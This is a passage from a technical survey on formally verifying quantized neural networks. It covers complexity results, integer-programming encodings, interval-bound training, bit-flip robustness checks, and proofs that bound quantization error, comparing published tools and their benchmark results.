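| Width given separately, in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Verification becomes PSPACE-complete only when a bit-vector specification is combined with a register exponentially wider than the problem's description. The top right entry has only the bit-vector specification and the bottom left has only the wide register, and neither is PSPACE-complete.

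Non-convexity does not explain the hardness either, although Alsmann and colleagues also stress that bit-vector formulas can describe non-convex sets, which a single system of linear constraints cannot. A certificate for "this system or that one" can include the choice of system, which keeps the problem in NP. Henzinger and colleagues observe that their logic is stronger than Boolean combinations of linear inequalities. Single bits are enough for such combinations, but the reduction needs operations on whole registers.

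It also needs the network, because the specification language has no shifts. The complexity of bit-vector logic also depends on shifts when widths are written in binary. With only bitwise operations and equality, satisfiability is NP-complete. Adding shifts by one place makes it PSPACE-complete, and adding shifts by any constant makes it NEXPTIME-complete.

The PSPACE result of 2026 may not cover the networks of 2021. In Henzinger and colleagues' model, a neuron can shift its sum by 2^k places in one step, and specifying the shift takes only one short number. In Alsmann and colleagues' model, a shift by c places is a multiplication by the fraction 1/2^c, whose denominator alone takes c + 1 bits. Very long shifts therefore need long descriptions, which may be what keeps the problem in PSPACE.

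The bottom left entry of the table has the weakest support. Its proof relies on a short counterexample existing even when the registers are exponentially wide, and derives this from the fact that solvable linear programs have short solutions. Alsmann and colleagues explicitly assume that quantizing the weights and constraints takes polynomial time. This can fail for very wide registers. With 2¹⁰⁰ fractional bits, 1/3 becomes a string of 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits, which no program can write out in polynomial time. If the constraints force an input to equal this rounded value, the only possible counterexample is exponentially long when written digit by digit.

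The fact about linear programs also concerns exact arithmetic. A network that rounds after each operation is not linear even when its activation pattern is fixed, and the proof does not treat rounding separately. These doubts do not affect the top row, which includes networks with 4- to 8-bit weights, because counterexamples there are short by construction.

### Inputs of unlimited size

For some other kinds of network, verification is harder than NP even with very few bits. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, such as the accounts and friendships on a social network. In each layer, every node computes new values from its own values and the sum of its neighbours' values. One might want to verify that the GNN flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute as a bot, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

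Sälzer and colleagues prove that this kind of query is PSPACE-complete for quantized graph networks, even with linear constraints, widths in unary, and 3-bit numbers. The hardness comes from the size of the graph. If a network has ten layers and each node may have four neighbours, a counterexample can be a tree with more than a million nodes. A program can search such a tree one branch at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. With a fixed number of layers and a small limit on neighbours, deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP.

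Many graph networks also give every node a sum over the entire graph, called a global readout. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a counterexample is NEXPTIME-complete for quantized networks with a readout. Checking one branch at a time no longer works, because the readout connects every node to all the others. If the number of nodes is bounded, the problem is NP-complete.

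Quantization can also make verification easier in theory. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the problem is undecidable for idealized graph networks with ordinary ReLU on undirected graphs, so no program can always give the right answer. The finite range of quantized numbers makes a complete method possible.

The same is true of transformers, the architecture of large language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input text makes a transformer answer "yes". This problem is undecidable for an idealized class of transformers, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable with a fixed number of bits. It is then in NEXPTIME if the transformer encodes word positions periodically, as many do, and NEXPTIME-hard if the encoding can be arbitrary.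 Limiting the text's length makes the idealized problem decidable too. That problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, so the notation again changes the complexity class.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. EXPSPACE contains NEXPTIME, so this paper and the one with the NEXPTIME result presumably define their transformers differently.

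### The same class, but harder in practice

Feedforward networks have a fixed number of inputs, and verifying them with few-bit weights is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. This is too optimistic as a forecast of running times, because translating one problem into the other can still make it much larger, even though the growth is polynomial. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case.

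The two problems also differ in structure. A ReLU has two linear pieces, so ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 patterns. A quantized neuron with an 8-bit output has up to 256 steps, so ten such neurons have up to 256¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴.

The steps also leave slack in linear relaxations. For y = ⌊x/4⌋, the relaxation allows y to vary by 3/4 even when x is fixed. If a neuron in the next layer adds 64 such outputs with weights of 1 or −1, the relaxation allows its sum to vary by 48 even when every x, and therefore the true sum, is fixed. The usual ReLU relaxation with tight bounds leaves no such slack when the input is fixed.

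Having few neurons also helps less when inputs are restricted to 0 and 1 than when they are real-valued. A real-valued query takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed. With 0/1 inputs, even a query about a single weighted sum with no activation function is NP-hard if the weights can have many bits, because checking whether the sum can equal a given target is the subset-sum problem. This check is easy when the weights have few bits, since the sum can take only a moderate number of values, but several neurons together can still encode 3SAT.

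Henzinger and colleagues thought their theorem partly explained the gap between tools. The steps are a better explanation for the 6-bit networks in their experiments, since the theorem requires registers far wider than 6 bits. Typical queries can also be much easier than the worst case, as the large speed-up from simplifying the clamps showed.

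## From 2022: Integer linear programming and interval bounds for quantized networks

In bit-vector logic, encoding the additions for a neuron that sums 784 products takes about 250,000 clauses. In an integer program, the same sum is a single linear equation because the weights are constants. The equation needs no multiplier circuits, and going from 6-bit to 8-bit numbers does not lengthen it. Only rounding and clamping are non-linear, and a few extra variables per neuron can describe them.

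Two groups published encodings of this kind in the autumn of 2022, both using the commercial solver Gurobi. *QVIP* presents one, along with a verification tool of the same name. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) present the other in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

### One neuron as an integer program

Rounding x′/2^k down means finding the integer q that satisfies

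q ≤ x′/2^k < q + 1

Since x′ is an integer, multiplying by 2^k removes the strict inequality, which solvers do not accept:

2^k · q ≤ x′ ≤ 2^k · q + 2^k − 1

The clamp has three regions, and each gets a 0/1 selector variable: a if q is too low, b if q is in range and c if q is too high. The example neuron has weights (3, −2), bias 1, a shift of 2 and an output from 0 to 3. If its inputs run from 0 to 7, x′ lies between −13 and 22, so q lies between −4 and 5. The whole neuron is then

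x′ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

4q ≤ x′ ≤ 4q + 3

a + b + c = 1

−4a + 4c ≤ q ≤ −a + 3b + 5c

3c ≤ y ≤ 3 − 3a

q − 2c ≤ y ≤ q + 4a

The fourth line picks the region that contains q. If b = 1, the last line makes y equal to q. If a = 1 or c = 1, the fifth line makes y equal to 0 or 3.

| Inputs | x′ | q | Selector | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 10 | 2 | b | 2 |
| (7, 0) | 22 | 5 | c | 3 |
| (0, 7) | −13 | −4 | a | 0 |

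The earlier query was whether the output can exceed 2 when x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3 or 4. Since the output is an integer, it would have to be at least 3. Even the linear relaxation rules this out, because the fifth line gives a = 0, so y is at most q, and q is at most 10/4 = 2.5.

The coefficients 4 and 2 in the last line replace the large constant M in the 2017 encodings. They can be this small because the ranges of q and y are known, and smaller constants make the relaxation tighter. Like Henzinger and colleagues' encoding, this one omits the clamp if the ranges already determine its result.

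Integer programs handle some arithmetic less well than bit-vectors do. Mistry and colleagues assume that values saturate on overflow, because their solver has no operation for wraparound.

### Two ways to choose the variables

*QVIP* replaces q and the three selectors with one 0/1 variable for every possible output. With rounding down, the example neuron becomes

v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1

y = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃

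−13v₀ + 4v₁ + 8v₂ + 12v₃ ≤ x′ ≤ 3v₀ + 7v₁ + 11v₂ + 22v₃

For x′ = 10, only v₂ = 1 works, since it requires x′ to lie between 8 and 11. The tool itself rounds to the nearest integer, which moves the limits by half a step. Each neuron has four constraints at any bit width, counting the two sides of the last line separately, but an 8-bit output can need 256 variables. The tool therefore first computes the range of every neuron and drops the values it cannot reach. In an example from the paper, this reduces the variables of one 6-bit neuron from 64 to 9.

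Mistry and colleagues use a variable for the rounded value, as in the first encoding, and express the clamp as a maximum followed by a minimum. They encode each of these with either two 0/1 variables and a large constant M or an "indicator constraint", which applies only when a 0/1 variable has a given value. Their encoding has no preliminary range analysis, so Gurobi must do any tightening of bounds. Neurons in the same layer can have different numbers of fractional bits. The next layer rounds its inputs to a common format, which requires another pair of inequalities per input.

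### Speed compared with bit-vectors

*QVIP* compares its tool with Henzinger and colleagues' bit-vector tool on the same 6-bit MNIST networks. Each query had a two-hour limit, and each tool used one processor thread. The table shows how many queries each tool solved, and the column headings give the hidden layer sizes.

| Permitted change | 64, bit-vectors | 64, QVIP | 100, bit-vectors | 100, QVIP | 64 and 32, bit-vectors | 64 and 32, QVIP |
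|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 of 99 | 99 | 82 of 98 | 98 | 21 of 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 93 of 99 | 99 | 22 of 100 | 97 | 3 of 49 | 42 |
| 3 | 70 of 96 | 96 | 4 of 96 | 91 | 0 of 48 | 21 |
| 4 | 53 of 97 | 97 | 0 of 99 | 80 | 0 of 49 | 10 |

On the 64-neuron network, the bit-vector tool took 8,555 seconds in total for the queries it solved, and the integer program took 14 seconds for the same queries. Both tools compute ranges first, so the difference must come mainly from the encoding and the solver. The paper's conjecture is that the many if-then-else operations slow down the bit-vector solver. A second hidden layer of only 32 neurons still made most queries with changes of 3 or 4 grey levels too hard.

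The 64-neuron network is the one that Henzinger and colleagues had supplied, although their paper gives it a second hidden layer.

Queries can be hardest at intermediate region sizes. For the 6-bit network with 100 hidden neurons, the tool, now using 28 threads, solved 97% of the queries with changes of up to 2 levels, 28% with up to 10 and 92% with up to 30. Small regions are usually easy to prove safe and large ones usually contain a counterexample that is easy to find, so the hard queries lie near the size at which the network stops being robust. This can affect difficulty more than the bit width does. On the more robust 8-bit network of the same shape, the tool solved every query with changes of up to 20 levels. By contrast, Giacobbe and colleagues' bit-vector solving times had grown with every additional bit.

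Mistry and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, from an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 16 neurons to one with two layers of 256, whose program has 278,485 variables. They also verified collision-avoidance networks, including ACAS-Xu. They report that their method solved significantly more queries than the bit-vector tools on most benchmarks and was about ten times faster on queries that both solved. Their 8-bit examples clamp numbers to the range −256 to 255, but the correct range, which their general formula gives, is −128 to 127.

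The choice of solver also matters. On 500 queries about whether two vehicles would collide, Gurobi needed 46 seconds in total, after the programs had taken 1,033 seconds to build. The free solver CBC needed 1,593 seconds and failed on five queries, and GLPK, also free, timed out on 191.

### The arithmetic of PyTorch

Both 2022 encodings assume that every scale is a power of two. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, allows any real scale and a zero-point, as in the 8-bit scheme of Jacob and colleagues. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode this arithmetic in a tool called EQV. If ŷ is a neuron's rescaled sum, including its bias and zero-point, the rounded output y satisfies

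ŷ − 0.5 + ε ≤ y ≤ ŷ + 0.5

The small constant ε represents a strict inequality. The clamp, which also implements ReLU, uses a large constant M, as in Mistry and colleagues' version. An 8-bit neuron therefore needs a few 0/1 variables instead of up to 256.

Before calling Gurobi, EQV tries two cheaper methods. It uses Marabou, the solver for partly binarized networks, to compute bounds. Marabou's methods are designed for ReLU, so EQV rewrites a clamp to the range 0 to 3 as

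3 − ReLU(3 − ReLU(t))

For t = 5, the inner ReLU gives 5, the outer one gives 0, and the result is 3. EQV also uses gradients to search for counterexamples, computing the rounded values but treating rounding as having slope 1.

The table shows how many of 100 queries about 8-bit MNIST networks timed out after 300 seconds.

| Hidden layers | Permitted change | Integer program alone | With bounds | With bounds and search |
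|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 16 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| 256, 256 | 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| 256, 256 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 512, 512 | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The bounds help most when the changes to the image are small, and the search helps most when they are large. With a 30-minute limit, the method proved the largest network robust on 88% of the images for changes of up to 4 levels. For changes of up to 8 levels, it proved robustness on only 16% and left 82% undecided. Running Gurobi and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

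Huang and colleagues compare EQV with QVIP but not with a bit-vector tool. On networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and changes of up to 4 levels, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 queries and EQV on none. The networks had the same shape but different weights and arithmetic, because QVIP does not support PyTorch's quantization scheme. The paper therefore presents the comparison only as a reference. The weights probably matter a great deal, since *QVIP* reports solving all 98 queries for the same change on its own 8-bit network of this shape, in 0.26 seconds on average.

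The tools also round differently. QVIP and EQV round halves up, and Mistry and colleagues round everything down. PyTorch's standard rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so it turns 2.5 into 2, while EQV's inequalities give 3. Exact halves are rare with arbitrary real scales, but an encoding must round them as PyTorch does to model the library precisely.

### Whether the solver's tolerance breaks exactness

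All three encodings are mathematically exact, but Gurobi computes in floating point. By default, it accepts a solution that violates an inequality by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable within 10⁻⁵ of an integer as that integer.

The inequalities 4q ≤ x′ ≤ 4q + 3 leave plenty of room for this. All their terms are integers, so a wrong q violates one of them by at least 1. Mistry and colleagues divide first and write the rounding step as

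x′/4 − offset ≤ q ≤ x′/4

where the offset is at least 0.75 and less than 1. For x′ = 8 and an offset of 0.875, q must be at least 1.125, so the wrong value 1 misses by a comfortable 0.125. However, they recommend an offset of 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers, because it is valid for every shift in the network. With 8 bits, the wrong value misses by only 0.000015. With 10 bits, it misses by less than 10⁻⁶, and Gurobi may accept it. An offset chosen for each shift would avoid the problem.

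A large constant M is also risky. If M is 1,000,000 and a selector that should be 0 is 0.00001, their product is 10, which can switch off a constraint that should apply. Mistry and colleagues lower the solver's integer tolerance to 10⁻⁹, which reduces the product to at most 0.001. Taking the constants from the neurons' ranges, as in the example, also helps.

*QVIP* derives ε from the arithmetic. If every term is a multiple of 1/16, any positive ε below 1/16 is correct, so there is again a wide margin. PyTorch's scales offer no such margin. A neuron with 784 8-bit inputs can have tens of millions of different sums. After multiplication by an arbitrary real number, some of these probably lie within 10⁻⁷ of a half-integer, where Gurobi's default tolerance cannot separate the two possible roundings. Huang and colleagues state that a suitable ε exists for each scale, which is true mathematically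 but does not guarantee that the solver can enforce it.

Tolerances loosen the constraints, so they tend to produce false counterexamples, which can be detected by running the integer network on them. A rounding error elsewhere in the solver can discard a region that contains a real counterexample, and the tool then wrongly reports that the network is robust. None of the three tools outputs a proof that a separate program could check, unlike CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which does so for binarized networks. Some MILP solvers use exact rational arithmetic, but these tools do not use them.

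### Training with interval bounds

A much faster approach computes only the range of values each neuron can take, without a solver. This rarely proves anything about an ordinary network, because the ranges widen from layer to layer. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow (*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, 2022).

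For each input, the method tracks the midpoint m of its range and the radius r, which is half the width. The range of a weighted sum has midpoint Σ wⱼmⱼ + b and radius Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two values, so the method applies them to both ends of the range.

In the example neuron, suppose x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3 or 4. The midpoints are 5 and 3.5, and the radii are 0 and 0.5, so x′ has midpoint 15 − 7 + 1 = 9 and radius 1. Dividing its range of 8 to 10 by 4 gives 2 to 2.5, and both ends round down to 2. Rounding narrows the range here, but it can also widen a range, just as it can magnify a small disturbance.

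The network is robust if the lower bound of the correct class exceeds the upper bound of every other class. Training penalizes every class for which this fails and gradually raises the permitted change from 0 to 4 grey levels. Like EQV's search, training treats rounding as if it had slope 1.

The resulting networks use 8 bits throughout. The MNIST network has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, more than the solver-based tools had handled. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, Lechner and colleagues certified the following shares of the test sets.

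| Dataset | Accuracy | Verifiable accuracy, change of 1 | Verifiable accuracy, change of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust version | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most accurate version | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

For a change of 4, they cite 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST for Henzinger and colleagues' tool. That comparison mixes the networks' robustness with the tools' speed, since the older networks were not trained for robustness and many of the older queries timed out.

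If the bounds fail to prove robustness, the network may still be robust, because the method ignores that two neurons can depend on the same input, as in the earlier x − x example.

Lechner and colleagues make the method complete by splitting the input region. If the bounds fail and an attack finds no counterexample, the program halves the region and tries again on each half. This must end for a quantized network because there are finitely many inputs and the bounds are exact for a single input. In practice, 784 pixels with nine possible values each leave far too many parts to check. Within 20 seconds, splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST and from 19.2% to 18.5% on Fashion-MNIST, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the training.

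The method largely failed on CIFAR-10. Depending on one training setting, the networks were either accurate with no certified robustness or robust with poor accuracy. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to the clamp. The ranges of many neurons reached both ends of the representable values, where the gradient is zero, so training could no longer narrow them. Jia and Rinard's binarized networks had reached a similar 22.6% for changes twice as large.

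A quantized network's output changes in steps, which can in principle help robustness. Suppose the inputs −2, 0 and 2 belong to alternating classes and each may change by less than 1. The regions around −2 and 0 meet at −1, where a quantized network can jump from one class to the other but a continuous function cannot. Lechner and colleagues prove that a robust quantized network exists for every such dataset with one-dimensional inputs.

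Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe each neuron's output as a linear function of the inputs plus or minus an error term, which keeps more information than an interval does. If a neuron stays within the clamp's limits, rounding to the nearest integer adds an error of at most 0.5. If two such neurons round the same x and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, x cancels and the two rounding errors leave a range of −1 to 1, however widely x varies. When a neuron's range crosses a limit, they enclose the staircase of rounding and clamping in a single sloping strip and prove that no narrower strip could enclose it. Handling the two operations separately would add two error terms per neuron. They use the method to bound the difference between a network and its quantized copy. They say exact integer programming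 and SMT methods still scale poorly.

### Flipped weight bits

Integer programs can also treat some weights as variables. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a network stays robust when an attacker can flip a few bits of any one parameter.

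A network with six million 8-bit parameters has 48 million possible single-bit flips, and verifying a separate network for each would take too long. BFAVerifier lets one parameter at a time vary over a range and computes linear bounds on the outputs, which covers all flips of that parameter at once. For example, flipping one bit of the 4-bit weight −1 gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. A single range from −5 to 7 would include many values that no flip produces, so the tool separates the negative values from the positive one. It splits a range further if the bounds are too loose.

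The parameters that remain unproved go into a single MILP. Each possible flip j has a 0/1 variable δⱼ, and exactly one of these variables in the whole program is 1. A weight w with possible flipped values w₁, w₂ and so on becomes

w + (w₁ − w)δ₁ + (w₂ − w)δ₂ + …

If the MILP is infeasible, no permitted flip can cause a misclassification in the region. Without the MILP step, the tool still gives a list that contains every vulnerable parameter, so an engineer can protect only the parameters on that list.

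Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 4- to 8-bit parameters, 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and one to four flipped bits. Computing bounds for whole ranges was up to 30 times faster than computing them for each flip separately, and the two methods proved a similar number of cases. BFAVerifier proved most of the ordinary networks in the benchmark safe from bit-flip attacks.

These networks are much larger than those of QVIP and EQV, but their arithmetic is simpler to verify. Only the parameters are integers, and the program converts them back to floating-point numbers before it runs the network. The MILP therefore has no rounding or clamping between layers and describes a real-valued model. A proof for a device that computes in integers throughout would also need rounding and clamping constraints.

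## From 2023: Carrying a guarantee from a full-precision network to its quantized copy

Verifiers for real-valued networks are unsound for quantized ones, but engineers can still use them if they separately prove a limit on how much quantization changes the network's scores. If the full-precision network is robust by a margin larger than those changes can remove, the quantized copy is robust too.

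### The margin argument

Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in a region, the full-precision network scores class A at least m higher than class B. Suppose also that quantization never moves either score by more than e in that region. In the worst case, A's score falls by e and B's rises by e. If s stands for the original scores and ŝ for those of the quantized copy, then

ŝ_A − ŝ_B ≥ (s_A − e) − (s_B + e) ≥ m − 2e

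If m is greater than 2e, the copy also scores A above the rival class throughout the region. If the same holds for every rival class, the copy is robust there.

Let the score of class A be the output of the earlier example neuron, with x₁ equal to 5 and x₂ equal to 3 or 4. The real-valued version gives 2.5 or 2, and the integer version gives 2 in both cases. So e is 0.5, and the margin must be above 1 for the proof to succeed. If class B always scores 0.75, the margin is 1.25, which is enough.

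If class B always scores 1.5, the margin is only 0.5 and the proof fails. Yet the integer network is robust, because 2 exceeds 1.5 for both inputs. The proof allows for a rise of 0.5 in B's score, which never changes. It also combines the smallest margin, at x₂ = 4, with the largest error, at x₂ = 3. Bounding the change in the difference between the two scores avoids the first problem but not the second.

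### Following the difference through the layers

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) present *QEBVerif*, a tool that proves quantization error bounds for networks with low-bit weights and activations, and describe it as the first sound and complete method for this. An earlier method, based on semidefinite programming, handled only tiny networks with ten neurons per layer.

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other can overestimate the error. Both networks always receive the same input, but subtracting their ranges can compare the original's output for one input with the copy's output for another. The range method that could not show that x − x is 0 has the same weakness.

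QEBVerif instead tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer. If w and x are a weight and an input in the original, and w̃ and x̃ are their quantized values, then

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x

The first term comes from the error in the previous layer, and the second from the error in the weight. Both terms stay small if these errors are small, however widely x varies. The tool sums the terms over all the neuron's inputs, adds the error in the bias, and allows for half a rounding step in either direction.

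In an example from the paper, a neuron computes 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The quantized copy uses weights of 1.25 and −0.25 and rounds its result to a multiple of 0.25. The original's output lies between 0.36 and 0.92, and the copy's between 0.25 and 1. Subtracting these ranges bounds the error between −0.67 and 0.64. Tracking the difference itself bounds it between −0.194 and 0.133, a range a quarter as wide.

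The activation functions need more care because the original network applies ReLU and the quantized copy applies a clamp. A ReLU neuron has three cases, depending on its range: always active, always inactive, or either. The clamp has six cases, so the tool has to cover 18 combinations.

The complete example network has a second hidden neuron, and QEBVerif's first stage bounds its output error between −0.245 and 0.118. The region contains only 49 quantized inputs, and evaluating both networks on all of them gives a largest error of 0.152. The error is therefore always below 0.2, but the first stage's bounds are too loose to prove it. QEBVerif then builds a mixed-integer program that encodes both networks with the same input and requires an error of at least 0.2. The program has no solution, which proves that the error stays below 0.2.

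### What QEBVerif could prove

A more precise version of the first stage bounds the outputs of both networks with linear functions of the inputs. When the tool subtracts one network's bounds from the other's, much of the dependence on the inputs cancels. The table compares this symbolic version with plain subtraction of ranges on MNIST networks. Each entry is the number of tasks, out of 150, that the method proved without the mixed-integer program. The tasks cover 30 images with changes of up to 3 grey levels, and error bounds from 1 to 8.

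| Hidden layers | Subtraction, 8 bits | Symbolic, 4 bits | Symbolic, 6 bits | Symbolic, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Some of the unproved bounds may be false. The mixed-integer program can determine whether they are, but Zhang and colleagues left the largest network out of that test. On the other four and an ACAS-Xu controller, the symbolic stage alone proved 60.2% of about 2,700 tasks. With the mixed-integer program and a limit of one hour per task, QEBVerif decided 85.7%. Adding the error ranges of the hidden neurons to the program as constraints raised this to 88.6%.

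For classifiers, these tasks bound only the score of the predicted class, but the margin argument also needs bounds for the other classes. The first stage already computes those bounds, but the mixed-integer program would need a separate run for each class.

Zhang and colleagues checked robustness separately, rather than using their bounds to prove it, for a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of one MNIST network, with 30 images and three sizes of permitted change. The 8-bit copy had smaller errors and was more robust. As the permitted change grew, the 8-bit copy's errors hardly increased, while the 4-bit copy's errors grew and it became less robust. This fits the margin argument, but two copies of one small network are too few to establish a general relationship.

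### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues bound the same error with a different description of the possible values. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

z = v + Mε

where v is the centre, M is a matrix and every entry of ε can take any value from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same entry of ε vary together, which is why the shared input cancelled in the earlier example of two rounded neurons.

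A weighted sum of zonotopes is again a zonotope, so linear layers lose no precision. Rounding and clamping do not fit this form, hence the sloping strip around their staircase. Suppose a neuron's value x lies between −1 and 4 before rounding to the nearest integer, and its output runs from 0 to 3. The narrowest strip is then

y = 0.857x + 0.214 ± 0.643

The strip includes impossible outputs, such as 4.2 at x = 4. A *constrained* zonotope excludes them with extra inequalities, here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3. The method must then solve two linear programs to bound each output of the network.

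Debbas and colleagues compute one zonotope for the full-precision network and another for its quantized copy, and subtract one from the other at the end. They tested ten ACAS-Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits around a single input. The table shows the average width of the error interval and the average time. One step of change is 1/256.

| Permitted change, in steps | Width, constrained zonotopes | Width, QEBVerif's symbolic stage | Time, constrained zonotopes | Time, QEBVerif's symbolic stage |
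|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.09 s | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 0.54 s | 0.64 s |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 0.69 s | 0.66 s |

Zonotopes give narrower bounds than QEBVerif for small regions but wider ones for large regions. With changes of up to 19 steps, the zonotope bounds differ by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so almost all of their width must come from the size of the region rather than quantization. Giving both networks the same input ε made almost no difference on average. The advantage for small regions also depends on precision. With changes of up to 6 steps, the width at 6 bits is 5.1 for zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif, but at 10 bits it is 3.7 for zonotopes and 2.8 for QEBVerif.

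Plain zonotopes take only a few milliseconds and give intervals about 60% wider than constrained zonotopes do. Even a width of 1.4 is too large to prove any of the error bounds Zhang and colleagues set for ACAS-Xu, the loosest of which was 0.4. Debbas and colleagues compared their method only with QEBVerif's first stage, not with its mixed-integer program.

### Compared with verifying the copy directly

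The margin argument can reuse an existing proof about the original network. The same margin applies to the 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit copies, and only the error bound changes. An error bound can also be reused for several properties of the same region. Direct verification must be repeated for each copy, but it doesn't need the original network.

Computing an exact error bound is unlikely to save time on a single robustness query, because QEBVerif's mixed-integer program encodes both the original network and the whole quantized network, and programs that verify quantized networks directly already need much the same encoding of the latter. The margin argument is therefore most useful when the fast first stage is enough. An error bound is also useful by itself when the output is a number, for instance if a controller must stay within a given tolerance of the version that engineers tested.

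The argument is conservative. An incomplete verifier may underestimate the margin, and the fast methods overestimate the error. The argument also cannot succeed on the occasional image for which only the quantized network is robust, whereas an exact integer encoding would prove such a case if it finished in time.

Rounding in the original floating-point program does not matter for this argument, because the device runs only the quantized copy and the exact real-valued model is used only in the proof. Rounding inside the verifier still matters, and QEBVerif computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

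The argument fails at very low precision because removing a fractional bit doubles the rounding step while the original network's margin stays the same. For the smallest regions of the ACAS-Xu controller, QEBVerif's symbolic stage proved all 25 error bounds at 10 bits, 24 at 8 bits, 10 at 6 bits and none at 4 bits. Plain subtraction proved 15 of them at 4 bits because the clamp keeps the ranges of a 4-bit network narrow, while the symbolic bounds accumulate large rounding errors over six hidden layers.

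Direct bit-vector queries, by contrast, became faster with fewer bits in Giacobbe and colleagues' tests. Direct verification is the natural choice for binarized networks, the extreme case, because the sign function turns a tiny change around zero into a jump from −1 to 1, and there is often no full-precision original with similar scores.

### A confidence limit for all inputs

A margin can also be useful while the network is running. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, look for the highest confidence a quantized copy can have on any input where its answer differs from the original's. If the copy's confidence is above this value, its answer must match the original's.

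In one example, a 4-bit copy disagrees with the original network on the input (0.7, 0), where the copy's two scores are about 0.06 and 0.01. The networks agree on (0.8, 0), where the copy's scores are much further apart, at about 0.13 and 0.01.

The CoMPAQt tool computes the limit with a mixed-integer program that covers every possible input. To keep the program manageable, it replaces the steps of each quantized neuron with a sloping band, which needs only two 0/1 variables per neuron. This can make the limit higher than necessary, but never too low. When the copy's confidence does not exceed the limit, the device tries a copy with more bits.

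This procedure always gives the original network's answer, and in tests on MNIST, ACAS-Xu and tabular data it was 3.8 times as efficient as running the floating-point network. Ordinary quantized networks were 1.4 times as efficient as the procedure but sometimes gave different answers from the original. A variant for very small devices uses several low-bit networks and warns the user when none reaches the required confidence. It matched the original on 99.994% of test inputs. The guarantee covers only agreement with the original, which may be wrong.

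### Choosing the number of bits

A tool can choose the quantization so that a requirement holds, instead of checking a finished copy. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) uses integer linear constraints to find, for each neuron, the fewest fractional bits that keep the error below a chosen threshold, then generates C code.

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, choose a number of bits for each layer by trial and proof:

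1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits with which the copy agrees with the original on a stored list of inputs.
2. The model checker ESBMC looks for a disagreement in small regions around one sample from each class.
3. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the search starts again. If there is none, the copy is proved equivalent to the original in those regions.

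The method found quantized copies with 2 to 4 bits per layer for tiny flower and seed classifiers, and 5 to 14 bits for ACAS-Xu networks. On MNIST, it succeeded when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could change and timed out when all of them could change. Every successful run accepted the first proposal, so these experiments did not test whether learning from counterexamples helps. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes running equivalence checks in parallel.

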